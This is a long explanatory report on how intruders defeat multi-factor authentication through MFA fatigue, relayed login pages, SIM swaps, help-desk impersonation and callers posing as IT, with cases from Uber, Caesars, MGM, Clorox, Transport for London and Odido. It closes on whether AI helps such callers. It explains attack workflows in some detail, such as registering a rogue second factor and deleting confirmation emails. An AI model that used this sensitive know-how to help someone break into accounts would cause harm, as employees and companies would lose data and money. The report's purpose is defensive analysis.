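Microsoft had been testing a remedy for MFA fatigue, called number matching, since November 2021. The login screen shows a two-digit number, which the employee has to type into the app on her phone to approve the login. If an intruder started the login, the number is on his screen, where she cannot see it, so she can no longer let him in with a careless tap. A guess would be right about one time in a hundred.

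Almost 10,000 organisations were using number matching daily by September 2022, according to Weinert. Microsoft later made it compulsory for prompts in its authenticator app, as TechRadar's *Microsoft thinks it has a new way to make 2FA security better* reported. Companies could also have the prompt show the application and approximate location of the login.

Weinert wrote that the two features "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies at Microsoft's customers. This is a vendor's summary of its own tests, and it does not separate the effect of number matching from that of the extra details. But the result is believable, because MFA fatigue relies on users being able to approve a login they know nothing about, and number matching prevents this.

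Number matching does not stop an intruder who talks to the employee, because he can see the number on the sign-in screen and tell her what to type. Weinert acknowledged this possibility and said that users should not accept a number that reaches them any way other than on their own sign-in screen. The advice is sound, but it relies on the judgment of an employee who may believe she is talking to her own IT department.

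If the Uber contractor simply got tired of the prompts, as Uber's statement suggests, number matching would very probably have kept the intruder out. But if the intruder was also posing as IT on WhatsApp, as he claimed, he could have sent the contractor the number there. The intruder's account is plausible, because the Cyber Safety Review Board heard of a few other cases in which intruders posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and urged employees to approve prompts.

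Microsoft seems to have reached a similar view. CentrumXP's *Microsoft Authenticator blokuje podejrzane powiadomienia MFA*, a Polish report on a later change to the app, reports the company's warning that an unexpected prompt can still be used for social engineering. An employee is more likely to believe a caller who says there is a problem with her account if her phone has just shown an alert. The app therefore began to hold back suspicious prompts and has blocked millions of them.

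### Relayed logins

An older kind of fake login page only records what the employee types. That is enough to steal a password, but a one-time code may expire before the intruder can use it. A relayed login removes this delay by passing whatever the employee enters to the real site immediately, and passing the site's responses back to her.

Suppose an engineer follows a link to what looks like her company's login page and enters her password. The relay enters it on the real site, which prompts for a six-digit code. The fake page prompts her for the same code, she types it, and the relay submits it while it is still valid. Because nothing in the code ties it to the page where she typed it, the real site accepts it and issues a session token, which goes to the intruder.

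A relay defeats number matching in much the same way. The real site shows the number to the relay, the fake page shows it to the engineer, and she types it into her phone. She expects the prompt because she believes she is logging in, so approving it isn't careless in the way that approving an unexpected prompt would be. Microsoft's 1 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often relayed logins succeed, and that rate could be much higher.

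Details on the prompt may reveal the intrusion, because the login comes from the relay's location rather than the employee's. She would have to notice the difference, and the location helps less if the relay uses a connection in her own city. She could also check the page's address, but the FBI and CISA list addresses used by Scattered Spider that combined the target company's name with words such as "sso", "okta" or "helpdesk". Many employees would find such addresses unremarkable.

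The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some intruders used toolkits that stole session tokens as well as passwords in this way. It therefore considers one-time codes and number matching still vulnerable to phishing, though better than approving a login with a simple tap. A security key resists the relay because it responds only to the genuine site.

An intruder can also get one-time codes without a relay. The FBI and CISA report that members of Scattered Spider posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to share theirs. The Uber breach would be another example if the Associated Press's account is correct. The telephone campaigns of 2025 and 2026 combine the two methods, with a caller guiding the employee to a relayed login page.

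### SIM swaps

Unlike prompts and relayed logins, a SIM swap doesn't require the employee to do anything. The intruder gets her phone company to move her number to a SIM card the intruder controls, using the same process the company uses every day for customers who have lost or replaced a phone.

Where account recovery also works by text message, an intruder who controls the phone number can get past both factors without stealing a password. The Board found that Lapsus$ took over online accounts using both login codes and account recovery messages.

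Some intruders persuade the phone company to move a victim's number, as the FBI and CISA report Scattered Spider has done. Lapsus$ often moved numbers itself. According to the Board, the group first collected basic information about a victim, including her name, phone number and customer records. It got some of this through fake emergency requests, in which a criminal poses as a police officer who urgently needs a customer's data to save a life. It also hijacked the accounts of phone company employees and contractors, and used the companies' customer management tools to move the numbers.

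Lapsus$ did not have to call anyone, so stricter questions for callers would not have stopped this. In the phone company's system, the change looked like one made by an employee.

The group also tried to buy access, advertising as much as $20,000 a week for insiders at several phone companies who would carry out SIM swaps. The advertisements are not proof that anyone was paid that much, and a researcher described much lower payments to the Board, with some shop employees taking as little as $500 to $1,000. Other intruders planted malware on shops' sales systems or stole devices that staff used to change customers' accounts.

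Phone companies told the Board that they must serve customers who have lost their identity documents, are travelling abroad or are escaping domestic abuse, and a strict check could lock out those who most need help. Some checks cause honest customers little trouble. One company said it had long caught suspicious SIM swaps by looking for requests whose details differed sharply from what it knew about the customer.

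Employers can avoid much of the problem if they stop sending codes by text. An authenticator app generates its codes on the phone, so an attacker who moves the number to another phone does not receive them. After an attack, one organisation in the Board's study turned off text codes worldwide and required either a number from the login screen or a hardware device. The Board ranks text messages and voice calls as the weakest form of MFA, though it agrees with the usual advice that any second factor is better than none.

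Lapsus$ also targeted a US phone company and tried to use its access to compromise mobile accounts associated with the FBI and the Defense Department. The evidence is screenshots that members shared in private chats, which Krebs saw and reported. The Board included the episode on that basis and said the attempt failed because the accounts had extra protections. At least one phone company could therefore already make some customers' numbers harder to steal, even for someone who had got into its internal tools.

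## Persuading the help desk to reset an account

A help-desk agent who believes an impostor can give him control of an employee's work account, much as phone company staff can move a customer's number to a stranger's SIM card. Two-factor authentication then doesn't stop the intruder, because the company has given him a second factor that he controls.

The most detailed official account of these calls is the advisory on Scattered Spider that the FBI and CISA updated in July 2025. The group used to send phishing messages to large numbers of people, but it now picks its targets more carefully and often telephones them. It goes after large companies and the outsourced support firms that run their help desks.

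### From the first enquiry to the takeover

Suppose the target is an engineer with wide access to her company's systems. The intruders first work out who she is and what she does, using business websites, social media, leaked databases and commercial intelligence tools, according to the advisory co-authored by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). They may also buy her password or take over her phone number. The help desk sees none of this. Reading her public profile leaves no trace on the company's systems, so any warning would have to come from elsewhere. For example, the security team might find her password for sale, or her phone might suddenly lose service.

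An intruder's first calls to the help desk are to ask how password resets work. The agent hears a routine question from someone who seems to be an employee. The caller gets no access, so the agent has little reason to check his identity or note the call. Taking a name and calling that employee back would expose him, but few help desks would do this for a general question.

Once the intruders know the procedure, they call employees and the help desk again to collect the information they need to reset the engineer's account. Each person who answers hears only one small request. Several calls about the same engineer in a short time would expose the caller, but nobody can see that pattern unless agents record enquiries as well as resets.

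By the time an intruder asks for the reset, he can answer the agent's questions with details that match the staff record of the engineer he is impersonating. This shows only that he has the information. Better evidence has to come from a source he doesn't control, such as the engineer's manager or a video call in which the agent compares his face with the photograph on file. Calling the engineer's mobile is a weaker check because the FBI and CISA place SIM swaps before these calls in the attack sequence, so the intruder may answer.

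If the agent agrees, the intruder gets a new password, a second factor registered to his own device, or both. The agent considers the problem solved and closes the ticket. The engineer's recent activity could still expose the intruder, for example if she approved a login on her phone ten minutes before the caller reported it lost. But the agent can notice this only if the help desk's software shows recent logins.

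The intruder then signs in through single sign-on and can open the engineer's applications. The warning sign is a login from an unfamiliar device and location soon after a reset. The engineer may also find that her own login has stopped working. If she calls the help desk and the agent treats this as another routine fault, the agent will miss the best evidence of the intrusion so far.

The agencies based this account of how an impersonation can succeed on FBI investigations and reports from other organisations. They don't say how many calls fail or how many intrusions included every step, so readers can't tell from it how often impersonation succeeds.

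### Why agents agree

A help-desk agent at a large company cannot recognise every employee's voice, and an agent at an outsourced support firm may never have met any of them. Agents therefore have to rely on questions, but other people can often find the answers to the usual ones. A manager's name may be on a networking site, and an employee number may be in an old data leak. Passwords and security codes are supposed to be secret, but the agent cannot ask for them when the caller says he has lost them and needs a reset.

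Help desk agents find it hard to stay suspicious because most callers are honest. Suppose one reset call in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and an agent flags 90 percent of impostors but only 5 percent of honest callers. In 100,000 calls, the agent would flag 90 of the 100 impostors and 4,995 honest employees. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged callers would be impostors, so the agent would reasonably conclude from experience that suspicion is nearly always a mistake.

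Agents also have incentives to grant the reset. Many help desks judge them partly on how quickly they resolve calls, and every extra check takes time. An employee locked out before a meeting will complain immediately if an agent refuses to help, while an agent who resets an account for an impostor may not hear about the mistake for weeks. Carelessness therefore only partly explains these mistakes, because even a conscientious agent who follows the procedure will let in a well-prepared caller if the procedure requires only facts that outsiders can find.

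### Okta's warning about administrators

Several of the best-documented victims are not technology firms, including two casino operators, a maker of household products and London's transport authority. Stock market filings, breach notices and court cases describe the attacks on them in more detail. Their help desks faced the same problem as a software company's, and at least some of them used the same identity providers.

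Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation*, first published on 1 September 2023, warned that several US customers had reported the same kind of call in recent weeks. The callers asked help desks to reset every second factor on the accounts of Super Administrators, who have the highest level of permission in Okta's system. The IP addresses that Okta published as evidence dated from 29 July to 19 August.

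The callers seemed to have the administrators' passwords already, or to be able to interfere with the system that checked them. They needed the help desk only to reset the second factor. A stolen password was therefore dangerous even at a company that used MFA, since one phone call could remove the MFA.

After the reset, the intruders signed in through services that hide a user's location, from devices that were new to those accounts. They gave other accounts more permissions and reset other administrators' second factors. In some cases they removed the requirement for a second factor. They also connected their own identity provider, which let them sign in as other employees, as described earlier. The feature they used, which Okta designed for purposes such as joining two companies' systems after a merger, worked as intended.

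Okta's warning shows that front-line agents at several companies could reset their employers' most powerful accounts. Okta did not name the customers or say how many there were, so the warning cannot show how common the calls were. It advised customers to check callers visually and to set alerts for full resets. Eight days later, it also advised them to stop help-desk staff from resetting the accounts of highly privileged administrators. A company has few such administrators, so handling their resets separately would inconvenience few people.

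### The casino operators

In a stock market filing, Caesars Entertainment (2023) attributed suspicious activity on its network to a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor. According to a breach notice published by the Maine Attorney General, the intruder gained access on 18 August 2023 and began copying data on or about 23 August.

Caesars noticed the intrusion within about a day, on 19 August according to its letter to the Maryland Attorney General, and says it quickly took steps to contain it. But the intruder began copying data about four days later and took the loyalty programme's database, among other things. Caesars confirmed the theft on 7 September. It does not explain in the filings why the containment failed.

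The intruders demanded $30 million and Caesars paid about half, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by SiliconANGLE (2023). Neither figure comes from Caesars. The break-in happened during the three weeks that Okta's warning covers, though this could be a coincidence.

MGM Resorts suffered a more visible attack in September 2023, when ransomware disrupted its hotels and casinos. The company estimated that the attack cost it about $100 million in profit (Palmeri, 2023), but it did not expect a material effect on its results for the year. This estimate measures lost business, while the reported Caesars ransom is only a payment to criminals, so comparing the two can't show that paying is cheaper.

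The evidence that the MGM attack involved a call to a help desk comes from security companies. Expel's *Okta cross-tenant impersonation* reports that intruders used the method in Okta's warning to deploy ransomware at MGM. According to The Stack, another firm, Huntress, suggested that the attacks on MGM, Caesars and Transport for London all began with a call to a help desk to reset credentials. These firms know the field well, but their statements are weaker evidence than the Caesars filing, in which the company describes its own breach to investors and regulators. If the firms are right about MGM, Okta had publicly described the method before the attack became news.

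### Clorox and Cognizant

Clorox, which makes household products, shut down some of its systems after an intrusion in August 2023 and then ran short of goods to sell. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, which had run its help desk for about ten years. The lawsuit includes extracts from recorded calls, whereas most accounts of help-desk impersonation come from investigators who pieced the calls together afterwards.

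Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts. In one, the intruder complains that he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers him one. The agents allegedly did not ask for an employee number or a manager's name.

The intruder called twice, posing as the same employee both times, according to Business Today (2025). Information Age reported Clorox's claim that on the first call the agent reset both the employee's Okta password and the second factor, which Microsoft's system handled, without verifying the caller. Although the two products came from different companies, one agent could reset both, so a caller who deceived that agent could get past both.

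Clorox claims about $380 million in damages, including more than $49 million for repairing its systems. Most of the rest is for revenue lost to disrupted shipments. No court has accepted these figures. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of making matters worse by responding badly to the attack.

Cognizant's spokesman, Jeff DeMarrais, told CRN that Clorox had hired the firm for a "narrow scope of help desk services" and that Cognizant had performed them reasonably (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). He said Cognizant did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, and he called Clorox's own system for stopping such an attack inept.

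The recordings should largely settle whether the agents followed Clorox's procedure, but they can't settle whether one employee's account should have been enough to cripple the company. Cognizant has a reasonable point on the second question, because a business with tens of thousands of resets over the years should expect an agent to get one wrong eventually.

In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling did not decide whether Clorox's account is true.

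If the transcripts are accurate, the agents skipped the checks altogether. The case is little evidence of whether the checks would have worked, since a prepared caller could have found an employee number and a manager's name in advance. Reports at the time linked the attack to Scattered Spider, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed this.

### Marks & Spencer and Transport for London

The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer often appears in lists of help-desk cases. Krebs reports a link between Scattered Spider and the breaches at Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. The group often impersonates employees, which makes a help-desk call plausible. But it also buys passwords and gets in through suppliers, so its usual methods do not prove how it entered a particular company.

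The evidence is better for Transport for London, which intruders entered on 31 August 2024. A senior officer at the UK's National Crime Agency said the intruders had obtained partial employee credentials from criminal marketplaces and forums, then used social engineering to request a second-factor reset. "It took multiple attempts to successfully reset that 2FA," the officer told reporters, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack* also traces the intrusion to the help desk. Transport for London has not published a detailed account of how the intruders got in.

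The intruders had access for four days. Transport for London cut off all remote access and disconnected its systems from the internet to get them out. Trains and buses kept running, but 148 systems stopped working, according to the National Crime Agency, including the booking service for disabled passengers. All 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords, which gave the organisation better evidence of who each person was than a telephone call could.

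Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. The judge in the criminal case put the repair work at about £25 million, excluding improvements to prevent another attack. The National Crime Agency gives £29 million in losses and recovery costs, and Infosecurity Magazine adds £10 million in income that Transport for London says it lost. The National Crime Agency has also said the damage could have reached £56 billion if the intruders had shut down the transport network. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair Sentencing Remarks* (2026) calls that estimate "highly speculative" because it rested on consequences that did not happen and were not intended.

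### What repeated calls do to the odds

The "multiple attempts" at Transport for London mean that the help desk refused the intruders at least once before letting them in. A simple calculation shows how this can happen at a fairly careful help desk.

If agents refuse 49 impostors out of 50 and nobody connects one failed call with the next, an intruder who calls 50 times has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting at least one reset. His chance passes 50 percent on the 35th call.

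The table compares this with three other arrangements. The intruder is willing to make 50 calls in each.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one reset |
|---|---|
| Nobody links failed calls | 64% |
| Agents share a log, and telephone resets stop after the third failed call | 6% |
| A second agent must also approve, checks separately and is fooled one time in 50 | 2% |
| A second agent must also approve, but passes nine in ten of the resets that the first agent accepts | 60% |

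A shared log cuts an intruder's attempts from 50 calls to three, but doesn't make agents better at spotting him. If each call has a 2% chance of success, his overall chance is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%.

It is hard to decide which failures to count together. If the log counts each employee's failures separately, an intruder can try 50 employees once each without reaching the limit and keep his 64 percent chance of success. If it counts failures across the whole company, honest people who forget an answer will soon shut down telephone resets for everyone. A practical log would need to link calls in another way, such as by the caller's number or similarities in his story, but a careful intruder can change both.

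A second agent helps only if the second decision is independent. If the agents judge the caller separately, the caller has to fool both on the same call, which happens once in 2,500 calls. The extra step achieves almost nothing if the second agent simply approves the request after seeing that a colleague has checked the caller. The decisions are also not independent if both agents ask the same questions, because a caller who has bought the answers will satisfy both. The second check needs different evidence, such as confirmation from the employee's manager.

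These figures assume that the intruder's chances stay the same from call to call, but the early enquiries described by the FBI and CISA suggest that they improve. Suppose his first ten calls each have a one in 50 chance of success, and what he learns from them raises that to one in ten for later calls. His chance of at least one reset in 50 unlinked calls rises to about 99 percent. An agent who refuses a reset can therefore still help the intruder by explaining which answer was wrong, and the refusal helps the company only if the agent tells someone else about the call.

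### The prosecutions

Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair each received five and a half years in prison on 16 July 2026 for the Transport for London attack. They had admitted conspiring to commit unauthorised acts that caused or risked serious damage, an offence under section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act. The CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* describes them as probably the first hackers successfully charged under that section. Flowers also admitted plotting against two US healthcare providers, SSM Health and Sutter Health. Police caught him in the act when they came to arrest him at home.

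The judge accepted that Flowers and Jubair had been reckless in attacking Transport for London and had not intended serious damage, and concluded that their main motive was "selfish bravado". Flowers had recorded videos of the intrusion and broadcast its progress to a small audience. At the time, he had just turned 17 and was on bail over ransomware attacks on US companies, while Jubair was serving a youth rehabilitation order, which Infosecurity Magazine says he received for offences connected to Lapsus$.

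Their guilty pleas do not cover the attacks on the retailers or the casinos. Krebs reported that both men were among those arrested in July 2025 over the attacks on Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op, and that unnamed sources identified Flowers as the person who gave anonymous interviews after the casino attacks. The sentencing judge said that Flowers remained under investigation.

Jubair still faces the US case, which contains the most direct allegations about help desks. Prosecutors say he and others repeatedly persuaded company help desks to reset users' passwords, and that on 8 January 2025 he tricked the US federal courts' help desk into doing the same, according to Fortune (2025). The two largest ransoms alleged in the complaint are payments of $25 million and $36.2 million by financial services firms in 2023, which together make up more than half of the $115 million that prosecutors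 say victims paid.

A separate US case against five alleged members, including Noah Urban and Tyler Buchanan, has ended in prison sentences for all of them. Martin reported that, of the other three, Ahmed Elbadawy and Evans Osiebo received 45 months each and Joel Evans two years. Martin says the charges included the attack on MGM, whereas Krebs describes Buchanan's guilty plea as covering a text-message phishing campaign in the summer of 2022. That campaign led to intrusions at more than 130 organisations, including the technology firms LastPass, Mailchimp and Signal. The sentences are therefore good evidence of the group's phishing, but they do little to establish who called MGM's help desk, if anyone did.

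The National Crime Agency says the action against Flowers and Jubair "effectively halted" Scattered Spider's criminal activity. It cites Microsoft's assessment that the arrests seriously weakened the group, which gives the claim some outside support. The agency also warns that other criminals may keep using the group's name. They could keep using its method too, since it depends on personal details that are still for sale and on help desks that accept those details as proof of identity.

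## Callers who pretend to be the help desk, and what AI adds

An intruder who can't convince a help desk that he is an employee can instead call employees and pretend to be from IT. Help-desk agents usually have some procedure for checking callers, however weak, but an engineer who gets such a call often has none. Unless she hangs up and phones the help desk herself, she has to judge the caller by how he sounds.

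CyberScoop reports that 11 percent of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with voice phishing, or deception by telephone. About three times as many began with software exploits. The voice phishing figure seems to include calls to help desks as well as calls from people posing as them, because Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher mentioned calls to help desks in discussing it. He called the method "extremely powerful" but time-consuming, since the caller has to be good at impersonation.

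### Why a live call defeats codes and prompts

*Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of these calls, as made by a group that Google tracks as UNC6671. A caller, usually someone the group has hired, rings an employee's personal mobile and claims to work in IT. The caller says that the company is moving everyone to passkeys, or that the employee has to update their MFA, and directs them to a copy of the company's single sign-on page that relays their login to the real one. The employee enters their password and then supplies the code or approves the prompt, because they think it is part of the set-up.

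A relayed login can work without a phone call, but a call helps with people who would otherwise hesitate. An engineer who gets a link by email can inspect the address, ask a colleague or leave it until tomorrow. On the phone, the caller answers her questions immediately and waits while she types. Larsen and colleagues point out that the caller's story also explains away the alerts that the intrusion sets off. A warning about a login from an unfamiliar device is roughly what she would expect while IT is changing her login.

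Calling the engineer's personal phone avoids the employer's monitoring, which can cover company phone lines and chat but normally not an employee's mobile. In more recent attacks, the group has also made its calls appear to come from the real help desk's number, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*. An engineer who checked her screen would see the correct number. Calling that number back would still expose the impostor, because faking a number changes what her phone displays and doesn't redirect the calls she makes.

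The web address offers little protection either. The group's addresses include the target company's name, as Scattered Spider's do, and it often starts using a new one within minutes of registering it. Lists of known phishing sites therefore probably won't include the address by the time the engineer gets the call.

The passkey story is a clever choice because a company that adopts passkeys has to give its staff the same instruction as the caller. Passkeys resist relayed logins, and Larsen and colleagues recommend them as a defence against this group. A company adopting them would do well to announce the change somewhere employees can check, such as an internal site they already use, and to tell staff that nobody will phone them about it.

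Once they are in, the intruders immediately register their own device as a second factor in the engineer's security settings, so that they can return after the session token expires without sending her another prompt. The engineer's own phone keeps working, so unlike an employee locked out by a help-desk reset, she has no fault to report. The company also has to remove the extra device. If it only changes her password, the intruders may be able to use that device to reset the password again.

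The company also has a chance to catch the intruders when they register a new device. Larsen and colleagues advise security teams to look for a second factor registered just after a failed or abandoned MFA challenge, an unusual sequence for an honest user. But they also say the intruders work fast enough to finish before the security team notices. A waiting period before a new device becomes valid would help more than an alert, although it would annoy people who have just bought a phone.

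The group has since begun hiding password changes from employees too. SecurityWeek reports that it uses mailboxes it has taken over to reset passwords for applications outside single sign-on, then deletes the confirmation messages. The US federal login standard relies on such messages as the backstop after account recovery, but an intruder with access to the mailbox can delete them before the employee sees them.

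### The Salesforce calls of 2025

In 2025 another group of callers posed as IT support and led employees to authorise a data-export application in their company's Salesforce account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (4 June 2025) attributes the campaign to a cluster that Google tracks as UNC6040. This approval gave the application an integration token, like the ones that intruders later stole from Drift.

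This method doesn't require a fake login page, because the employee can log in to the real Salesforce site with her own password and second factor and then approve the connection as the caller suggests. Even a security key would not help, because it confirms only that she is on the genuine site. A company can prevent the theft by letting only a few administrators connect new applications, so that an ordinary employee cannot approve the connection even if she believes the caller.

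Google was among the victims. It published its warning in June 2025, and on 5 August it added a note saying that similar activity had affected one of its corporate Salesforce accounts that same June. The account held contact information, and Google finished notifying those affected on 8 August. Whittaker (2026) reports in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* that the intruders got in by tricking a Google employee over the phone. He lists the network equipment maker Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral as victims of similar attacks.

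Google employs some of the people who know most about these calls, but the employee who answered the phone either never learned what they know or was not helped by it. A caller has to convince only one of Google's many employees, so it would be unfair to conclude that the company was unusually careless.

The total damage is harder to establish. Unit 42 reported that the intruders claimed to have stolen more than 1 billion Salesforce records in two campaigns. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and a "record" may be only a name and a phone number.

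### UNC6671 and its brand names

Calls from people posing as IT staff and asking for logins became common in early 2026. In January, a cluster called UNC6661 phoned employees and claimed that their company was updating its MFA settings, according to ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*. UNC6671 appeared at about the same time and used the ShinyHunters name at least once to frighten a victim. Larsen and colleagues think the two operate independently, because UNC6671 has its own messaging accounts, leak site and way of registering web addresses.

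By May the group had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK, mostly companies that used Microsoft 365 or Okta. Once inside, it searched for words such as "confidential" and then used scripts to copy files, in one case more than a million. The logs often recorded the copied files as viewed rather than downloaded, so a security team that watched only for downloads could miss the theft.

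The group then emailed the company and usually gave it 72 hours to respond. If the company didn't reply, the group left threatening voicemails for executives and, in severe cases, used swatting, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home.

The group called itself BlackFile until May, when it announced on its leak site that it was shutting down "under this name". In August, Google's analysts connected it to four other brands, Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. According to the Redact site, however, an affiliate had hijacked BlackFile. Google's evidence is overlapping infrastructure and shared templates for the fake login pages. The analysts accept that several groups renting the same phishing service, or a split among former partners, could also explain this. They think it more likely that one set of people uses all five names, perhaps to hide how many companies it has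 breached.

BlackFile's payments are better documented than its membership. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google's analysts examined 18 BlackFile wallets that had received 141.65 bitcoin, worth about $10.69 million at the time of the transactions. Some of the bitcoin arrived after the shutdown notice. Opening demands ranged from $1 million to more than $3 million, and negotiation often cut them by 50 to 75 percent. In just over 53 percent of the cases Google tracked, the final payment averaged $750,000.

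At that average, about 14 payments would account for the whole $10.69 million. The number of payments could be higher, because Larsen and colleagues wrote in May that the group often lowered its demands to the low six figures once a victim engaged. Either way, a fair number of companies seem to have paid, given that Google had counted only dozens of targets. The total also covers only the wallets Google knows about, so it is best read as a minimum.

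The group's targets changed over the year. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* tracks them by month:

| Period in 2026 | Sectors that UNC6671 targeted |
|---|---|
| April and May | Insurance, medical devices, utilities, internet governance and law firms |
| June | Media, entertainment, energy and specialist legal practices added |
| July | A narrower range |

Google's analysts say the group moved towards private equity, law and financial firms in June and July, apparently because they hold more sensitive information. SiliconANGLE's *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied to BlackFile crew* (2026) lists several firms whose names appeared in the group's phishing addresses, including the investment companies Blackstone, KKR and Apollo. None of the firms had confirmed a breach, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also on the list, said none had occurred. The addresses show that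 the group planned to call these firms' staff, but not whether anyone fell for the calls.

Technology companies were among the earlier targets. *Google стверджує, що хакери телефонують фінансистам заради зламу телефона і шантажу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Google's analysis, lists source code and other valuable intellectual property among the things the groups wanted. A caller who can get a financier's files can get an engineer's by the same method.

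In June and July the group registered a new address about every 1.6 days, compared with every 2.2 days earlier in the campaign. Publicity has not slowed it much. Google and Okta published their findings on 6 and 7 August, and GuidePoint Security saw the group register more addresses afterwards. Other callers from the same circles were still a concern in November. Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026), published on 20 November, covers voice phishing, cloud data theft and extortion by affiliates of the Com against healthcare and financial organisations.

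### Calls over Microsoft Teams, and requests for remote access

From January to April 2026, intruders posing as IT support approached more than 150 employees through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, according to SecureWorld's *'Hi, This Is IT'* (2026). Teams can let people at different companies contact each other, so the intruders set up their own organisations with names resembling an internal IT department. Unit 42, which discovered the campaign, found 26 separate identities behind the approaches.

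Once an employee accepted the chat, the intruder called her. Help Net Security's *Vishing campaign abuses Microsoft Teams to give attackers a foothold* reports that many calls went unanswered or lasted only seconds as he worked through his list. The employer can at least monitor the system that carries these calls and block chats from unknown organisations, but it has no such control over calls to an employee's mobile.

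Alerts from workplace chat programs more than quadrupled in data published by Unit 42, from 1,490 in July 2025 to 6,799 in June 2026. Unit 42 linked 99 percent of the alerts to phishing by chat or voice. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, because Unit 42's parent company released new tools for spotting abuse of Teams. The count also includes low-severity alerts, so it is a poor guide to the number of successful attacks.

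A third group, UNC3753, targets the employee's computer. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes how its callers used deception to gain remote access at dozens of US law, finance and professional firms between January and May. An intruder who controls a computer where the employee is already logged in may not need her password or second factor.

These campaigns differ mainly in what the caller asks for:

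| Campaign | What the caller wants the employee to do | What the intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6040, 2025 | Authorise an application in Salesforce | A token that lets the application export data |
| UNC6661 and UNC6671, 2026 | Log in on a copied page and pass on a code or approval | A session, and often a second factor of his own |
| UNC3753, 2026 | Allow remote access | Use of a computer that is already logged in |

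A company that trains its staff only to distrust login pages has therefore prepared them for one request out of three.

### The Odido call

The public rarely hears these calls. In September 2026, Dutch police released audio from one that had led to a data theft at Odido, a Dutch telephone company, affecting about 6.2 million people.

Nieuws.nl's *Nederland* (2026) sets out the police account. A Dutch-speaking man called Odido's customer service and posed as a colleague from IT. He said the employee had to log in to an internal system to fix a problem, and he used so much of the company's terminology that the employee believed him. The details he gave led the employee to a copy of Odido's login page, where the employee entered a username and password and then a verification code. The caller said the problem was solved, and the two thanked each other. Near the end of the call he said, "You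 have nothing to worry about," according to the Dutch audio quoted in Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026).

This was the attackers' second attempt. Someone posing as an IT worker had called the day before, and Odido had become suspicious and warned its staff about possible fraud, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026). The second call, on 6 February, succeeded anyway. This is unusually clear evidence of how much a warning achieves. The warning may not have reached the employee who took the second call, and a general warning about fraud is easy to forget when the caller sounds like a friendly colleague and seems to know the right terms. But within a day, Odido had done what security advice usually recommends.

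Sources earlier gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS a different account, Security Management reports. They said the intruders first collected passwords through phishing emails, then phoned the employees to get them to approve a login, and took over several accounts. The police account of the call is more reliable because they have a recording, but it does not rule out that the intruders also took over other accounts by email. The difference matters to a company choosing its defences, because better email filtering could have interrupted the attack NOS described but not the one on the recording.

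ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and demanded €1 million (Darroch, 2026, *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack*). Odido refused to pay, and the group published the data in four parts. The data included bank account numbers, dates of birth, and passport and driving licence numbers, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Odido Data Breach*. NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026) reports that police saw several "strong indications" of Dutch involvement, including the call.

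In July, police urged the caller to come forward and warned that they might publish his voice. He did not come forward, so they broadcast it on 7 September. ShinyHunters called the police "a big joke" and threatened another attack in the Netherlands, according to IamExpat's *Odido breach*. Nieuws.nl's *Politie krijgt ruim 120 tips na geluidsfragment Odido-hacker* (2026) reports that police received more than 120 tips within a week of the broadcast.

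### What AI adds

The security researcher Troy Hunt wrote about the Odido recording: "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." Whittaker says more broadly that the top voice phishers do not use AI, despite what security marketing suggests. He bases this partly on years of reporting, including what hacking groups have told him about their methods. Criminals' accounts are not fully reliable, but other evidence also supports his claim. UNC6671 hires people to make its calls, and Larsen and colleagues found mistakes in some of its follow-up emails that suggested a person had written them.

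Google's wider research gives a different impression. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale" use, and listed gaining initial access among the uses. The September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". These findings are compatible with Whittaker's account because Google's trackers cover attackers of every kind, including those who look for software flaws, while Whittaker is writing about a small number of skilled callers. The best callers may see no need for AI even if attackers in general use it heavily.

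Whether that will last depends on which parts of the job are hard. One hard part is finding out who works at a company, what they can access and how to reach them, and a language model can gather and sort public information much faster than a person can. It is less clear that a model could have supplied the internal company terms that made the Odido caller convincing. If those terms were not public, he must have got them from documents, earlier calls or someone who had worked there, and a model would have needed the same source.

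AI would help callers more obviously with language. A group that wants to rob a Dutch company by telephone currently needs a fluent Dutch speaker, and there are far fewer of those than English speakers. This probably gives companies in smaller language areas some protection. Software that speaks good Dutch would remove that protection and weaken one of the clues that led the police to suspect Dutch criminals.

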